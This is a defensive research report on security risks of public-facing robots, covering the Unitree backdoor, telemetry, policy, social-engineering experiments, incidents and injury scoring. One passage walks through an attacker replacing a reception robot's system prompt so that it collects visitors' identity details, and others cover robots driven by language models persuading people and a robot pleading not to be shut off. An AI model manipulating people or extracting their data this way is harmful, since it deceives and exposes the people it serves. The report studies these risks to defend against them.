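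A sale avoids some of these problems but may give control of updates to a company the robot's owner did not choose. The Robot Report notes that Maxvision has specialised in biometric authentication and video identification for security. That isn't evidence of misuse, but a hotel that bought a French robot may want to know who now holds the keys used to sign its updates.

Owners of an unsupported robot can put it on an isolated network or retire it. Before buying a robot, a hotel can ask how long the maker will provide updates and whether the robot will work without the cloud. Makers could deposit their code with a third party, which would release it to customers if the company failed.

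### The Go1's undocumented remote access

Suppliers' software can also let outsiders in while a robot's maker is still in business. In March 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre described a hidden remote access service in the Unitree Go1, a robot dog sold as a companion. The service, CloudSail, came from another Chinese company and started whenever the dog was switched on. It opened a connection from inside the owner's network, which firewalls generally allow.

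Unitree's robot dog had a remote access service that the company had neither documented nor asked owners' permission for. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025) reports that anyone with the right access key could control the dog and use it to reach other devices on the owner's network. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) adds that a public web service showed where the dogs were and let anyone watch the cameras of online dogs without logging in. An attacker could also take full control of a dog if its owner had kept the default password.

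Unitree received a first, unconfirmed report over Twitter in December 2023. The researchers published their findings on 21 March 2025 and emailed the company the next day. Unitree cancelled the known key on 23 March, but the software stayed on the robot dogs and would work again if anyone issued a new key, so AHA! advises owners to disable it.

AHA! scored the flaw 6.1 under CVSS, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-2894* gives it 6.6. Both scores are medium, although the press called the flaw critical. The formula lowers the score because the attacker needs a privileged key, but it doesn't account for how many robot dogs one key can give access to.

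The researchers' report does not state whether the backdoor was deliberate, as ZME Science's *These robot dogs kept going viral on social media* points out. A support tool that developers forgot to remove would look much the same. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that bad intentions and sloppy development would be "equally bad". That may be true for an owner whose camera is exposed, but the difference matters to a government because better testing can help a careless maker avoid another backdoor but won't stop a hostile maker from hiding the next one better.

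The evidence on the Go1 comes from researchers, not from a known attack in a public place, and the Go1 is not mainly a social robot. But similar machines work in public, such as the newer Go2, which Taipei began using for street patrols in August 2025, according to Red Hot Cyber.

### What the G1 sends to its maker

A stronger accusation against the G1 is that it spies on the people around it. On 9 September 2025, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches of Alias Robotics recorded what a G1 sent to two servers over ten minutes, capturing the data just before the robot encrypted it. The robot sent a status report of about 4.5 kilobytes every 300 seconds. He also found sound, video and mapping data inside the robot, but in a companion paper he, Makris and Finisterre acknowledge that their limited inspection could not confirm that this data left it.

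| Data | Found inside the robot | Seen leaving the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Battery, joints, tilt, running programs, memory use | Yes | Yes |
| Sound from two microphones | Yes | Not confirmed |
| Camera video | Yes, with software for streaming to a cloud | Not confirmed |
| Maps and location | Yes | Not confirmed |

The robot sent 187,378 bytes to one server and 27,301 to the other, an average of about 2,900 bits per second (214,679 × 8 / 600). That is far too little for continuous live video and less than a normal voice call needs. Both papers also give a rate of 1.03 megabits per second for the first server, but at that rate it would have received about 77 megabytes, roughly 400 times the measured amount. The quoted rate may be a momentary speed rather than an average.

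The measurements also don't rule out that the robot sends out what it sees or hears. Two or three status reports add up to at most 14 kilobytes, and the rest of the traffic, which is most of it, could include a compressed photograph or the text of a conversation. The G1's chat program also uses a separate connection to a third server, and ten minutes is a short sample.

Mayoral-Vilches calls the G1 a Trojan horse and infers that Unitree intended covert surveillance. He cites its fixed server addresses, its encrypted settings, reporting programs that restart if someone stops them, and the lack of any notice to owners or way to opt out. These features would make spying easier, but they also have ordinary explanations. Makers monitor batteries and motors to predict breakdowns, encrypt settings to protect trade secrets, and restart programs that crash. The lack of notice is harder to excuse,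 and he considers it a breach of European data-protection law, though his view is not a court ruling.

He rated the robot's security B+ overall and considered it better than the industry average. One reason he gave was that it had no built-in secrets, although he had found an encryption key shared by every G1. His company has a commercial interest in finding flaws.

Unitree replied that its robots work offline by default and connect to the internet only when the user authorises it. According to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics addresses robot security flaw update imminent*, the company said that connected robots send only basic data, such as serial numbers and health status, to servers in Singapore or the user's region. It also promised not to collect private data without consent and to improve its permission settings. The status reports mostly match this description, but Mayoral-Vilches found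 no way for users to give consent. The robot's settings list one server for China and another for everywhere else. This is consistent with Unitree's account, but a server's location doesn't determine who can read the data on it.

A year later, no independent audit of the whole robot had settled the dispute, according to Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions*. A convincing audit would record all the robot's connections for weeks, including while people talk to it.

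Mayoral-Vilches advises organisations to block the servers. But the G1's update program uses the same servers, so a hotel that blocks them permanently may miss software fixes. The hotel could put the robot on a separate network and open the connection only to install updates.

### The dispute over foreign-made robots

American politicians have used findings like these to argue for keeping Chinese robots out of the country. In June 2026, members of both parties introduced the GUARD Act in the House of Representatives. It would have security agencies review humanoid and four-legged robots from China and other countries that the United States designates as foreign adversaries. Robots that failed could not enter the country, and any not reviewed within a year would automatically face restrictions, according to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security fears* (2026).

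Other measures moved faster. Chen's *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (2026) reported that the House passed a bill in July to bar the military from using Chinese robots. Later that month, the Federal Communications Commission announced a ban on imports of new foreign-made humanoids. The ban covers more than Chinese products, although ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) describes China as the main target.

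Even if the Go1 and the G1 contain no deliberate backdoor, a government could order their maker to hand over data or send a special update to robots in a particular building. The robots would install the update because it would have a genuine signature. Mayoral-Vilches notes that Chinese law requires companies to give the government access to data on request. Supporters of the GUARD Act also fear sabotage and want to act before Chinese robots become as common as Chinese drones, according to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026).

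A robot's country of origin is arguably a poor guide to its security. The Double and Aethon's hospital robots are American, and temi has Israeli roots, yet all had serious flaws. The evidence about Unitree doesn't show that the Chinese state directed the company to spy. Ownership can also change. Pepper and NAO now belong to a Chinese company, and the Association for Advancing Automation points out that this may make them harder to sell in the United States.

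Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports* (2026) reports that John Moolenaar, a sponsor of the act, also accuses Chinese companies of using subsidies to flood the market and possibly bankrupt American makers. This economic motive doesn't disprove the security risk, but it is another reason for caution, because it gives lawmakers a reason to support a ban even if the risk is small.

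A ban could also slow research. Chinese companies shipped more than 97% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, and even the American chipmaker NVIDIA chose Unitree hardware for its research robot. Improve the News' *UniPwn flaw lets hackers take control of Unitree robots* relays the objection that developers have no American humanoids to work with, which is an exaggeration because Agility Robotics and Figure make them. Critics in China worried that NVIDIA's partnership with Unitree would leak data to the United States, according to OECD's *NVIDIA-Unitree Humanoid Robot Collaboration Sparks National Security Concerns in China* (2026).

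The measures also seem poorly matched to the robots people meet in public places. The import ban covers humanoids and the GUARD Act adds four-legged robots, but neither covers the more common wheeled delivery robots, such as those from Pudu and KEENON, which carry similar risks. The import ban applies to new robots and doesn't remove those already in use. If the ban drives a maker out of the American market, that maker's existing robots may stop getting updates.

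A ban makes most sense for military bases and government offices, because a spy would gain the most there and no test can rule out a hostile update later. For restaurants and hotels, testing every maker's robots to the same standard would probably prevent more harm, because it would also find flaws in American and European products.

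## How can a hijacked or imitated robot deceive people?

A hijacked or imitated robot can deceive people by asking for something a genuine robot might need, such as an open door or a visitor's date of birth. Security specialists call this social engineering, which means persuading a person to give up access or information instead of breaking into a computer. Postnikoff (2020) applies the term in *Robot Social Engineering* to robots that use social skills to manipulate people. The evidence comes from experiments, most of them small, not from known crimes.

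### Four deceptions

A hijacked robot is the real machine under an attacker's control. Its logo and location are genuine, so a visitor who inspects it will find nothing wrong.

An attacker can create an impostor robot without hacking by buying or renting a common model, adding a hospital's logo and driving it through the front door. *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (Colledanchise, 2021) points out that people use cash machines without wondering whether they are authentic, although criminals do tamper with card readers. A sign saying that the robot is genuine is weak protection, because the attacker can bring one too. Staff who know which robots the hospital owns are harder to fool.

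A person can also deceive the robot by posing as an authorised user, for example to open a compartment or hear a patient's details. *Can you be my mum?* (2025) warns that robots run by language models could expose private information in hospitals and homes. Face recognition only partly prevents impersonation. Surve and colleagues cite an experiment in which light patterns made from ordinary photographs fooled commercial 3D face authentication 79.4% of the time when it relied on depth alone.

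Checking staff cards is a better way to catch people who falsely claim to be staff than relying on the robot to detect lies. In *Bringing Human Robot Interaction towards Trust and Social Engineering*, Aroyo gave the child-sized research robot iCub the role of a police investigator, and it detected lies with 75% accuracy. If it were equally accurate with liars and honest people, and 100 of 10,000 people who claimed to be staff were lying, it would catch 75 liars and accuse 2,475 honest employees. Only about 3% of its alarms would be correct.

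A hidden operator is a person who speaks through a robot while people believe they are talking to software. Remote operation is often honest, but it becomes deceptive when people reveal things they wouldn't tell a stranger. An attacker can use a hidden operator with a hijacked robot or an impostor. In the main experiments below, a person likewise controlled all or part of the robot's conversation, so the results show more about what a human fraudster could do with a robot's body than about what software could do alone.

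### Asking to be let in

*Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) describes a March 2016 experiment in which a TurtleBot, a small wheeled research robot, asked passers-by to let it in or out of the locked doors of two Harvard dormitories. A hidden operator drove the robot and chose its phrases. In some trials it carried a box of cookies and claimed to be delivering them for an invented company. Signs at the doors discouraged residents from letting others in, and students had received an email about thieves less than a week earlier. The TurtleBot is not mainly a social robot, and the dormitories were not public places, although the public could usually enter the courtyards.

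In a similar experiment, described in *Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate*, Wolfert, Deschuyteneer and colleagues (2020) put Pepper, a social robot, near a secured entrance in a Ghent building whose lower floors house a public library. Staff had strict instructions to let nobody in. Pepper first appeared as itself, and later held a pizza at lunchtime.

| Robot and request | Who met it | Helped it through |
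|---|---|---|
| Harvard, plain robot, going out | Individuals | 4 of 10 |
| Harvard, plain robot, going in | Individuals | 3 of 16 |
| Harvard, plain robot, going in | Groups | 10 of 14 |
| Harvard, cookie delivery, going in | Individuals | 16 of 21 |
| Harvard, cookie delivery, going in | Groups | 8 of 10 |
| Ghent, plain Pepper, going in | Staff | 8 of 20 |
| Ghent, pizza delivery, going in | Staff | All of about 12 |

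An obvious errand made the biggest difference for people on their own. Many Harvard students said they couldn't tell what the robot was trying to do without one, but when it had cookies, almost all said it was delivering them. The pizza also kept Pepper's hands full, which gave staff a reason to hold the door.

Three out of 16 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 46%. The Harvard results also don't support the researchers' claim that individuals were as likely to help the robot get in as get out. The rates were 19% and 40%, and 26 people are too few to show whether that difference is real.

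Groups may have been more helpful because each member expected someone else to object. Novelty probably also mattered, since one student said she let the robot in only to share the video on Snapchat. As delivery robots become familiar, fewer people will hold a door to get a video, but more may do it out of habit.

People mentioned a possible bomb in 15 trials and still helped the robot in 13 of them. People helped in 29 of the other 57 trials, and this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.078). The interview answers are also hard to compare, because interviewers asked people who had helped about their concerns but asked the others why they had refused.

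A confident person may well do better than a robot at getting in, but neither team tested this by having a person make the same request at the same door. Booth and colleagues mention a US government report from around 1999 in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts.

### Personal questions and risky choices

Aroyo, Rea and colleagues (2018), in *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction*, tested whether a robot could win people's trust and then exploit it. They left 61 Italian adults one at a time with iCub in a laboratory furnished as a playroom. The experiment had three stages:

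1. iCub made small talk that included personal questions, many of them similar to the security questions that websites use to reset passwords. An experimenter controlled the timing of its scripted lines.
2. The participant had 20 minutes to find five hidden eggs for a prize of €7.50. iCub, now running by itself, gave reliable hints on request.
3. iCub offered those who succeeded a bet. If they found a sixth egg, their prize would double, but otherwise they would lose it. The robot encouraged them to try.

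In the first stage, 92% of the participants answered every question. All 37 people who found the five eggs then took the bet, and 62% of them said afterwards that iCub had influenced them. Only 16 won, so the bet was worth an average of €6.49 (16 × €15 / 37), about €1 less than the prize the 37 already had, although they couldn't have known this in advance. The researchers paid everyone €15 regardless of the result.

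These results are weaker evidence of manipulation than they seem. The study had no comparison group that played with a robot that stayed neutral about the bet, or with instructions on a screen, so some or all of the 37 might have gambled anyway. The stake was small, and some participants were happy to keep playing. It was also reasonable to follow a robot whose hints had always been correct. Before answering the personal questions, participants had signed a consent form that promised confidentiality, and they said they would have given a person much the same answers.

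Five participants said they felt more open with iCub because a machine can't have ulterior motives. Another comment was that the robot behaved ethically because someone ethical had programmed it. A hijacker could exploit this belief, because the person controlling a robot may not be the person who programmed it.

The Ghent team also studied whether people would disclose personal information to a robot, with only five participants. A researcher told each participant that the task was to evaluate Pepper's conversation in Dutch, then left the room. The hidden operator chatted through Pepper about everyday subjects such as cars, and obtained about one piece of personal information per minute. In one conversation, the participant revealed their age, date of birth and first car. In a third test, Pepper gave four people recruited in a library a list of office chores. All four plugged an unknown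 USB stick into a laptop, and three opened a sealed envelope and showed the robot its contents.

Kaspersky's *Social exposure* (2019), the security company's own account of the joint research, concludes that robots can effectively extract sensitive information from people who trust them. It bases this on five conversations, which are weak evidence for such a broad claim. The USB result is no stronger, because even if only half of all people would plug in the stick, four in a row would do so one time in 16. Wolfert and colleagues are more cautious and suggest that participants may have been obeying the experimenter rather than the robot.

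An imitation of a real person might be more persuasive. In another of Aroyo's experiments, 16 people in Japan thought they were assessing the teaching skills of an android built to look like Hiroshi Ishiguro, a well-known robotics professor. The android asked them to go behind a curtain that was off limits, delete recordings and shred papers marked confidential. On a scale that gave partial credit to people who obeyed only after repeated requests, obedience averaged 90% for requests the group considered appropriate and 75% for inappropriate ones. Nine of the 16 then kept the android's secret from the experimenter. But the experiment didn't compare the android with an ordinary robot, so people may not have obeyed because of the professor's face.

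### Are robots good tools for fraud?

The argument that hijacked robots are useful for deceiving people has four premises: people comply with robots, they comply more than they would with a voice or a screen, they don't notice that an attacker has taken over, and the attacker profits.

**People often comply with robots, but it depends on the request.** Thirteen of the 16 individuals at Harvard didn't help the plain robot in. But Booth and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which all 26 participants followed a robot during a simulated emergency, including some who had already seen it take pointless detours. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) summarises other, conflicting findings. People obeyed a robot security guard more often if they saw it as humanlike, but several other experiments found that a humanlike appearance made no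 difference. One experiment found that people were more likely to obey a robot with authority, and another found the opposite.

A robot's persuasive technique also matters. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) cites a robot that got people to help it for nearly 30% longer by drawing on their cultural background, and another that got people to reveal intimate details by first sharing "secrets" of its own. A language model could adapt such methods to each listener. In *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots*, Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025) connected Pepper to GPT-4 Turbo and had it argue with 12 people about how to divide money between charities, lessons between school subjects and ingredients in a meal. The results suggest that such a robot can influence decisions, although how well it did so depended heavily on context. Participants responded well to polite,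 reasoned suggestions and expressive gestures, but wanted arguments better suited to them personally. This is the most relevant test of a robot without a hidden operator, but 12 people are too few for a reliable success rate, the study didn't compare the robot with a chatbot, and the choices had no real consequences. Newer models may well be more persuasive than GPT-4 Turbo.

**People comply more with a robot than with a voice or a screen on some requests, but apparently not on others.** *The benefit of being physically present*, a survey of 33 experiments, found that robots were more persuasive in the room than on a screen. But in *Comparing a Computer Agent with a Humanoid Robot* (2007), Powers, Kiesler and colleagues found that people were more guarded with a robot in the room. They interviewed 113 people about their health and habits, using a robot in the room, a live video of it, or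 an animated version. People typed an average of 15.7 words about their own bad behaviour to the robot in the room, compared with 28.6 to the animated character on a monitor. The researchers had expected this, since people worry more about being judged when someone is physically present. People still liked the robot in the room best.

More recent work doesn't show that a robot's body gets people to reveal more. *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025) found that people expressed themselves in similar ways to a human, a robot and a voice assistant without a body. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a trial of chatbots without robots, found that people disclosed more by text than by voice. A fraudster who only wants information might therefore do better with a text chatbot, though a robot is more useful for getting somebody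 to open a door.

None of these experiments tested the premise that people don't notice when an attacker takes over a robot. A proper test would let people use a robot normally for several days, then put an attacker in control and see who noticed. The existing evidence shows only that people seldom question a strange robot's right to be there. According to Harvard SEAS, one person in the dormitory study stopped to consider whether the robot had authorisation. A member of one group asked whether it had an access card and got no proper answer, but the group let it in anyway. At Ghent, four employees challenged Pepper. Staff who hear a robot every day could also notice if it asked a new question, while a first-time visitor has nothing to compare it with. The premise is therefore more plausible for visitors than for staff.

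**The attacker profits.** No robot experiment measured this either. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) cites reports in which ordinary social engineering accounts for 17% of data breaches, at an average cost of $4.77 million per breach. That cost is the victim's loss, which can be much larger than the attacker's income.

A robot also collects information slowly. At the Ghent rate of one item per minute, a robot that talked for eight hours without a break would collect 480 items, or five each from 96 people. Someone who sent 100,000 fraudulent emails would need a success rate of only about 0.1% to reach as many victims, and would not risk being filmed by a security camera. A robot makes more sense for someone who wants to enter a particular building or target a particular patient. Robots could collect far more if one flaw in a maker's cloud let an attacker reprogram 1,000 of them and use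 a language model to hold the conversations.

### A reception robot asks for identity details

Suppose a hospital's reception robot normally asks visitors for their name and the ward they want. An attacker replaces its system prompt so that it also asks for a date of birth, home address and identity card number, supposedly to print a visitor's pass. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) describes how chatbots can use the same trick to persuade users that a task requires personal details. The hospital could interrupt this fraud at each step.

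1. A visitor approaches the robot. A sign next to it lists the two permitted questions and asks people to tell the desk if they hear any others. Some visitors will ignore it, as the Harvard students ignored the signs on their doors.
2. The language model produces the question about the date of birth. A separate program could check each sentence before the robot speaks and block requests for identity details. This would work against a changed prompt, but an attacker with root access could switch it off, and an impostor robot would never have had it.
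3. The visitor hesitates and looks towards the desk. A receptionist who knows the two permitted questions can tell the visitor not to answer, then press the robot's stop button. Staff should do this even if the robot objects. The World Economic Forum (2018) describes an experiment in which a small NAO robot begged people not to switch it off. They took about three times as long to decide, and 13 left it on.
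4. The visitor answers, and the robot sends the details to the attacker. A firewall that lets the robot contact only approved servers could block this. It wouldn't help if the attacker could read the conversations in the maker's cloud.
5. That evening the attacker phones the visitor, claims to be from the hospital and mentions the right ward to sound convincing. The visitor can still avoid losing money by hanging up and calling the hospital's published number. The call would also alert the hospital.

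Early reports greatly reduce the number of people who disclose details to the robot. If half of the visitors give their details and one in 20 tells staff about the odd question, the first report comes from the 20th visitor on average, after about ten people have disclosed something. If the sign raises the reporting rate to one in five, the first report comes from the fifth visitor on average, after two or three disclosures. If nobody is at the desk until the afternoon, the robot may have questioned 100 visitors by then and collected details from 50 of them.

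An impostor robot would be harder to stop by technical means than a hijacked one, because the hospital doesn't control its software or internet connection. But it would have to stand in the lobby without staff challenging it. A receptionist who sees an unexpected second robot there should call security, even if it has the hospital's logo.

### Children, patients and older people

Among these groups, the evidence that robots can influence people is strongest for children. Wolfert and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which children aged four to six readily told a robot secrets despite instructions not to. They also cite a 2018 experiment in which eight-year-olds gave in to social pressure from robots, while adults resisted. The 2011 study doesn't show that children confide in robots more than in a friendly adult. A child in a hospital lobby may know their home address or when the family will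 be away, so a robot there shouldn't ask children for personal details.

None of the experiments described above specifically recruited hospital patients. Patients have good reason to answer a robot's questions, because hospitals need to check identities, often several times a day. Some are also in pain, sedated or afraid of losing their place in a queue. But a patient who has just given a nurse the same information may ask why the robot needs it again.

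Older people are also largely missing from these studies. The average age was 21 in the Harvard study, 31 in the treasure hunt and 24 in the android experiment, and the oldest person in the health interviews was 57. Dementia or loneliness could make some older people easier to deceive, but others may refuse to talk to a robot or not understand its synthetic voice. Studies of students can't show which effect is stronger, so we shouldn't assume that a 75-year-old is an easy target.

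Personality tests may not identify the likely victims. In the treasure hunt, people who scored as hard to manipulate on questionnaires also answered all of the iCub robot's questions. A hospital would do better to restrict what the robot can ask anyone than to guess which visitors need protection.

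## How likely are these attacks, and how severe?

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have publicly confirmed that a malicious hacker broke into a robot working in a public place. But researchers have found hundreds of flaws in robots and turned many of them into working attacks. If criminals start attacking these robots, insults, spying and disruption are more likely than injuries. How badly a hijacked robot could hurt someone depends mainly on its weight, its strength, what it carries and who is nearby.

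Researchers can find a flaw, or even demonstrate it on their own robot, without anyone having used it in a real attack. Pudu's cloud flaw, for example, has no known victims.

### Attacks on unwilling victims

The clearest real attacks on robots took place in homes. In May 2024, hackers took over at least three Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuum cleaners within a week, in Minnesota, Texas and California, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*. The hackers steered the robots remotely and yelled obscenities through their speakers (AI Incident Database, *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs*, 2024). One victim, the lawyer Daniel Swenson, changed his account password, but the abuse started again. PC Gamer writes that it ended only when he switched the robot off.

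Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which an attacker tries passwords leaked from other services, according to OECD's *Robot Vacuum Hacked to Hurl Racial Slurs* (2025). That would explain how the attacks hit three distant states in a week. The Bluetooth flaw researchers found in Ecovacs robots is a less likely cause, because the attacker would have had to go near each home. But a stolen password doesn't fully explain why the abuse continued after Swenson changed his, unless the service kept the attacker logged in.

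The hijackers had no obvious way to make money from the intrusion, so some people will evidently take over a robot just to frighten or insult strangers. A robot in a lobby would give them a larger audience. Swenson noticed the intrusion only because someone was shouting, and a hijacker who watched in silence might have kept access undetected for months.

Several other events could be mistaken for robot hacking or its consequences. In the Cologne assault case, ABC News' *Police confiscate robot that groped 16-year-old girl* (2026) reports that one of the two suspects is the robot's presumed owner and that the two allegedly streamed the incident online. Police were still examining whether they had programmed the movements in advance or steered the robot live. In Philadelphia, people physically attacked two Uber Eats robots within two weeks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphians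 are messing with Uber Eats delivery robots* (2026).

In a confirmed intrusion in November 2026, someone illegally accessed customer data through the website of the robot maker HD Hyundai Robotics. The data included names, phone numbers and encrypted passwords (설 (2026), in *HD현대로보틱스 홈페이지 해킹⋯가입자 개인정보 최대 10개 항목 유출*). Nothing in the cited report suggests that the intruder reached any robots.

| Event | Social robot? | Public place? | What happened |
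|---|---|---|---|
| Ecovacs vacuums, 2024 | No | No | Malicious intrusion |
| Cologne humanoid, 2026 | Unclear | Yes | Alleged assault by the people controlling it |
| Philadelphia delivery robots, 2026 | Borderline | Yes | Vandalism |
| HD Hyundai Robotics, 2026 | No robot known to be affected | No | Malicious intrusion into a website |

### What an empty record means

The lack of confirmed cases could mean that attacks are rare, that nobody detects them, or that victims keep quiet. For example, suppose 100,000 robots work in public places for a year and no intrusion becomes public. If every intrusion became public, a true average of three a year would produce no public cases only about 5% of the time (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05), so the true average would probably be lower. But if only one intrusion in 100 became public, an average of 300 a year would be just as likely to produce no public cases.

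Attacks are hard to detect because robots stop, take odd routes and misunderstand people every day for innocent reasons. A waiter whose robot circles a table will probably just restart it, which may erase some of the evidence of any attack. The research firm Gartner warns that when an attack distorts an AI system's judgement, the result is hard to tell apart from the system's normal adaptation to its surroundings, according to 장 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] "로봇 오작동인 줄 알았는데 해킹?*. To tell the difference, staff would need a record of who sent each command.

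Victims also have reasons to stay silent. A restaurant gains nothing by announcing that a stranger drove its robot around the dining room. HD Hyundai Robotics, by contrast, detected the suspicious access on 19 November, confirmed the leak the next day, and had posted an apology on its website by 23 November. Many countries require companies to report leaks of personal data, but those rules may not cover an attack that only changes where a robot goes.

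The lack of recorded attacks is better evidence about attacks that people would notice than about hidden ones. If a hotel robot began shouting racial slurs at guests, someone would film it and post the video. Such attacks are therefore probably rare, at least in countries whose news travels widely. Attackers could be copying robots' maps or listening through their microphones much more often without anyone noticing.

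### A database of 1,134 flaws

The Robotic Hacking Community's database lists publicly known flaws, so the number of records doesn't show how many robots are vulnerable or how many attacks have occurred. A single record might describe a flaw in one laboratory prototype or in every robot a company has sold.

Only 255 of the 1,134 assessed records are specific to robots, so the large share that attackers could exploit without touching the hardware mostly describes other things, such as AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. gives separate figures for those 255:

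| Finding | Records | Share of the 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitable over a network, with no login and no action by the user | 167 | 65.5% |
| Confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 | 49.8% |
| Possible serious effects on physical safety | 81 | 31.8% |

Makers may have fixed some of the other 128 flaws without saying so. For AI software, 90% of flaws had a confirmed fix. Robots may be harder to update, or their makers may document fixes less well, but either way a hotel can't easily find out whether its robot is safe.

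The safety figure is the group's own assessment and does not mean that anyone has demonstrated 81 dangerous attacks. The group built the database with help from VicOne, a security company that sells protection for robots and so benefits if the problem looks serious. According to CTFtime, a listing site for hacking contests, VicOne researchers also organise the related Robotic Hacking Village. VicOne's involvement doesn't make the counts wrong, but it is a reason for outside reviewers to repeat the safety ratings.

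The number of recorded flaws also depends on which robots researchers examine. Cheap, popular robots that a laboratory can buy will have more recorded flaws than expensive ones that makers only lease to hospitals. Flaws in a maker's cloud service may never receive a CVE, and a robot may have no entries only because nobody has examined it.

### How the Reachy Mini flaw scores 6.5

CVSS 3.1 adds a number for how easy a flaw is to exploit to a number for its impact. The flaw in the Reachy Mini Lite, whose settings page let anyone on the same network replace the system prompt, scores as follows:

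Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.84

Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60

The first number in each line is a fixed constant. In the exploitability line, 0.62 means that the attacker must be nearby, 0.77 means that the attack is simple, and the two values of 0.85 mean that it needs no login and no help from a user. The 0.56 means a complete loss of integrity, because the attacker can replace all the robot's instructions. The researchers demonstrated no loss of confidentiality or availability, so those add nothing to the score. The unrounded total is about 6.43, which CVSS rounds up to 6.5, or medium severity.

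If an attacker could exploit the same flaw from any network, the attack vector value would rise from 0.62 to 0.85. This would raise the exploitability score to 3.89 and the total to 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5, or high severity.

Akingbola and colleagues also scored the related flaw that lets a malicious web page save a new personality to the robot. The page can be anywhere on the internet, which raises the first factor to 0.85, but someone on the robot's network has to open it, which lowers the last factor to 0.62. The two changes cancel out, so this flaw also scores 6.5.

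Rating an attack lower because the attacker must be nearby makes sense for a robot in a locked laboratory, but that requirement hardly limits who can attack a robot in a hotel lobby. A lobby with 300 visitors a day has about 110,000 visits a year. The hotel may offer those visitors Wi-Fi, and a guest using a laptop is unlikely to attract attention. If the hotel's network keeps guests' devices from reaching the robot, the network's settings protect it, not the distance. Having to be nearby does limit how many robots one person can attack, since the attacker has to travel to each lobby and may appear on its security cameras.

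### Scoring the risk of injury

CVSS 3.1 was designed for computer systems in general, and its impact formula has terms only for confidentiality, integrity and availability, not for bodily injury. A vulnerability that let a nearby attacker take complete control of a robot without a login or anyone's help would score 8.8 for both a desktop robot that can only turn its head and a 41-kilogram humanoid.

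FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, partly addressed this in version 4.0, published in 2023. The person scoring a flaw can now add a safety label, which is "Present" if exploiting the flaw could cause serious injury or worse and "Negligible" if it could cause minor injuries at most. This label doesn't change the score, but an organisation that uses the product can recalculate the score for its own setting, and a risk of serious injury can then raise it.

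Alias Robotics proposed a different solution, the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System, which includes safety and the consequences for other systems in its severity score. Buyers would therefore see the danger in the score itself, without reading a separate label or doing their own calculation. The drawback is that whoever scores the flaw doesn't know where each robot works, and the same delivery robot is more dangerous in a ward of frail patients than in an office.

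CVSS 4.0 deals with this better in principle because it lets the hospital decide, but few restaurants or hotels have anyone who could do the calculation. Robot makers could help by publishing scores for two or three typical settings.

Surve and colleagues scored whole robots instead of single flaws. They compared 39 kinds of attack with 35 defences, and rated Pepper, the G1 EDU and Digit, a warehouse humanoid, between 39.9% and 79.5% for security maturity. These percentages rate a robot's defences and don't measure how likely an attack is.

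### Four hijacked robots compared

A moving robot's kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. The table uses this formula with assumed round figures for mass and speed, except for the humanoid's mass, which is that of a G1. Real models vary a lot.

| Robot | Assumed mass and speed | Energy | Worst plausible harm in its usual setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop robot | 1.5 kg, doesn't travel | Close to zero | Spying, fraud, frightening speech |
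| Restaurant server | 80 kg with food, 1 m/s | 40 joules | Burns, a fall, bruised legs |
| Hospital delivery robot | 300 kg loaded, 0.75 m/s | 84 joules | Crushing, a patient's fall, missing medicine |
| Humanoid | 41 kg, 2 m/s | 82 joules | Blows, a fall onto a child |

The restaurant server has about half the energy of the hospital robot, but its load can matter more than the force of the impact. The Korea Daily's *Serving Robot Accident* (2026) reports that on 14 November 2026, a child in a South Korean restaurant collided with a serving robot carrying hot galbitang, a beef rib soup, and suffered second-degree burns. The child had looked away for a moment as the robot approached. The hospital expects the child to need a year of outpatient treatment, according to 김 (2026), in *서빙로봇과 '쾅' 부딪친 아이, 화상 입어…"형사 고소 진행중*.

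This was an accident, and serving robots are borderline social robots. But a hijacker could cause the same injury by making a robot turn or brake suddenly while carrying soup. The child's parent argued that a cover or a lower shelf for hot food could have prevented the burns. Either would help against both accidents and attacks.

If a robot keeps pushing after it hits someone, the danger also depends on how hard it can push. A wheeled robot can't push harder than its tyres grip the floor. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, the limit is about 390 newtons for the restaurant server (0.5 × 80 × 9.8) and 1,470 newtons for the hospital robot, which is roughly the weight of 150 kilograms. The motors may well be too weak to reach these limits. Still, a heavy robot that pins a patient against a wall is more dangerous than you would expect from the modest energy figures in the table.

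A humanoid can also strike with its arms or fall. If its centre of mass drops by 0.6 metres, a 41-kilogram robot releases about 240 joules (41 × 9.8 × 0.6), about three times its kinetic energy when it walks into someone at 2 metres per second. Malfunctions have already hurt people. A humanoid at a public demonstration in Chengdu collided with and injured an elderly spectator, according to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026).

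The tabletop robot is physically the safest but can still do serious harm in some settings. In a hypothetical care home attack, an attacker might use it to persuade a confused resident to reveal bank details or take the wrong pills.

### What still protects people after a takeover

An attacker with root access can often remove limits that exist only in the robot's main software, such as a maximum speed or collision detection. The attacker can't raise the motors' physical top speed or keep the robot running after its battery runs out. A separate safety controller also keeps working if the main computer can't change its settings, as does a bumper wired directly to the motors' power supply. A bumper that only reports contact to the main computer may become useless.

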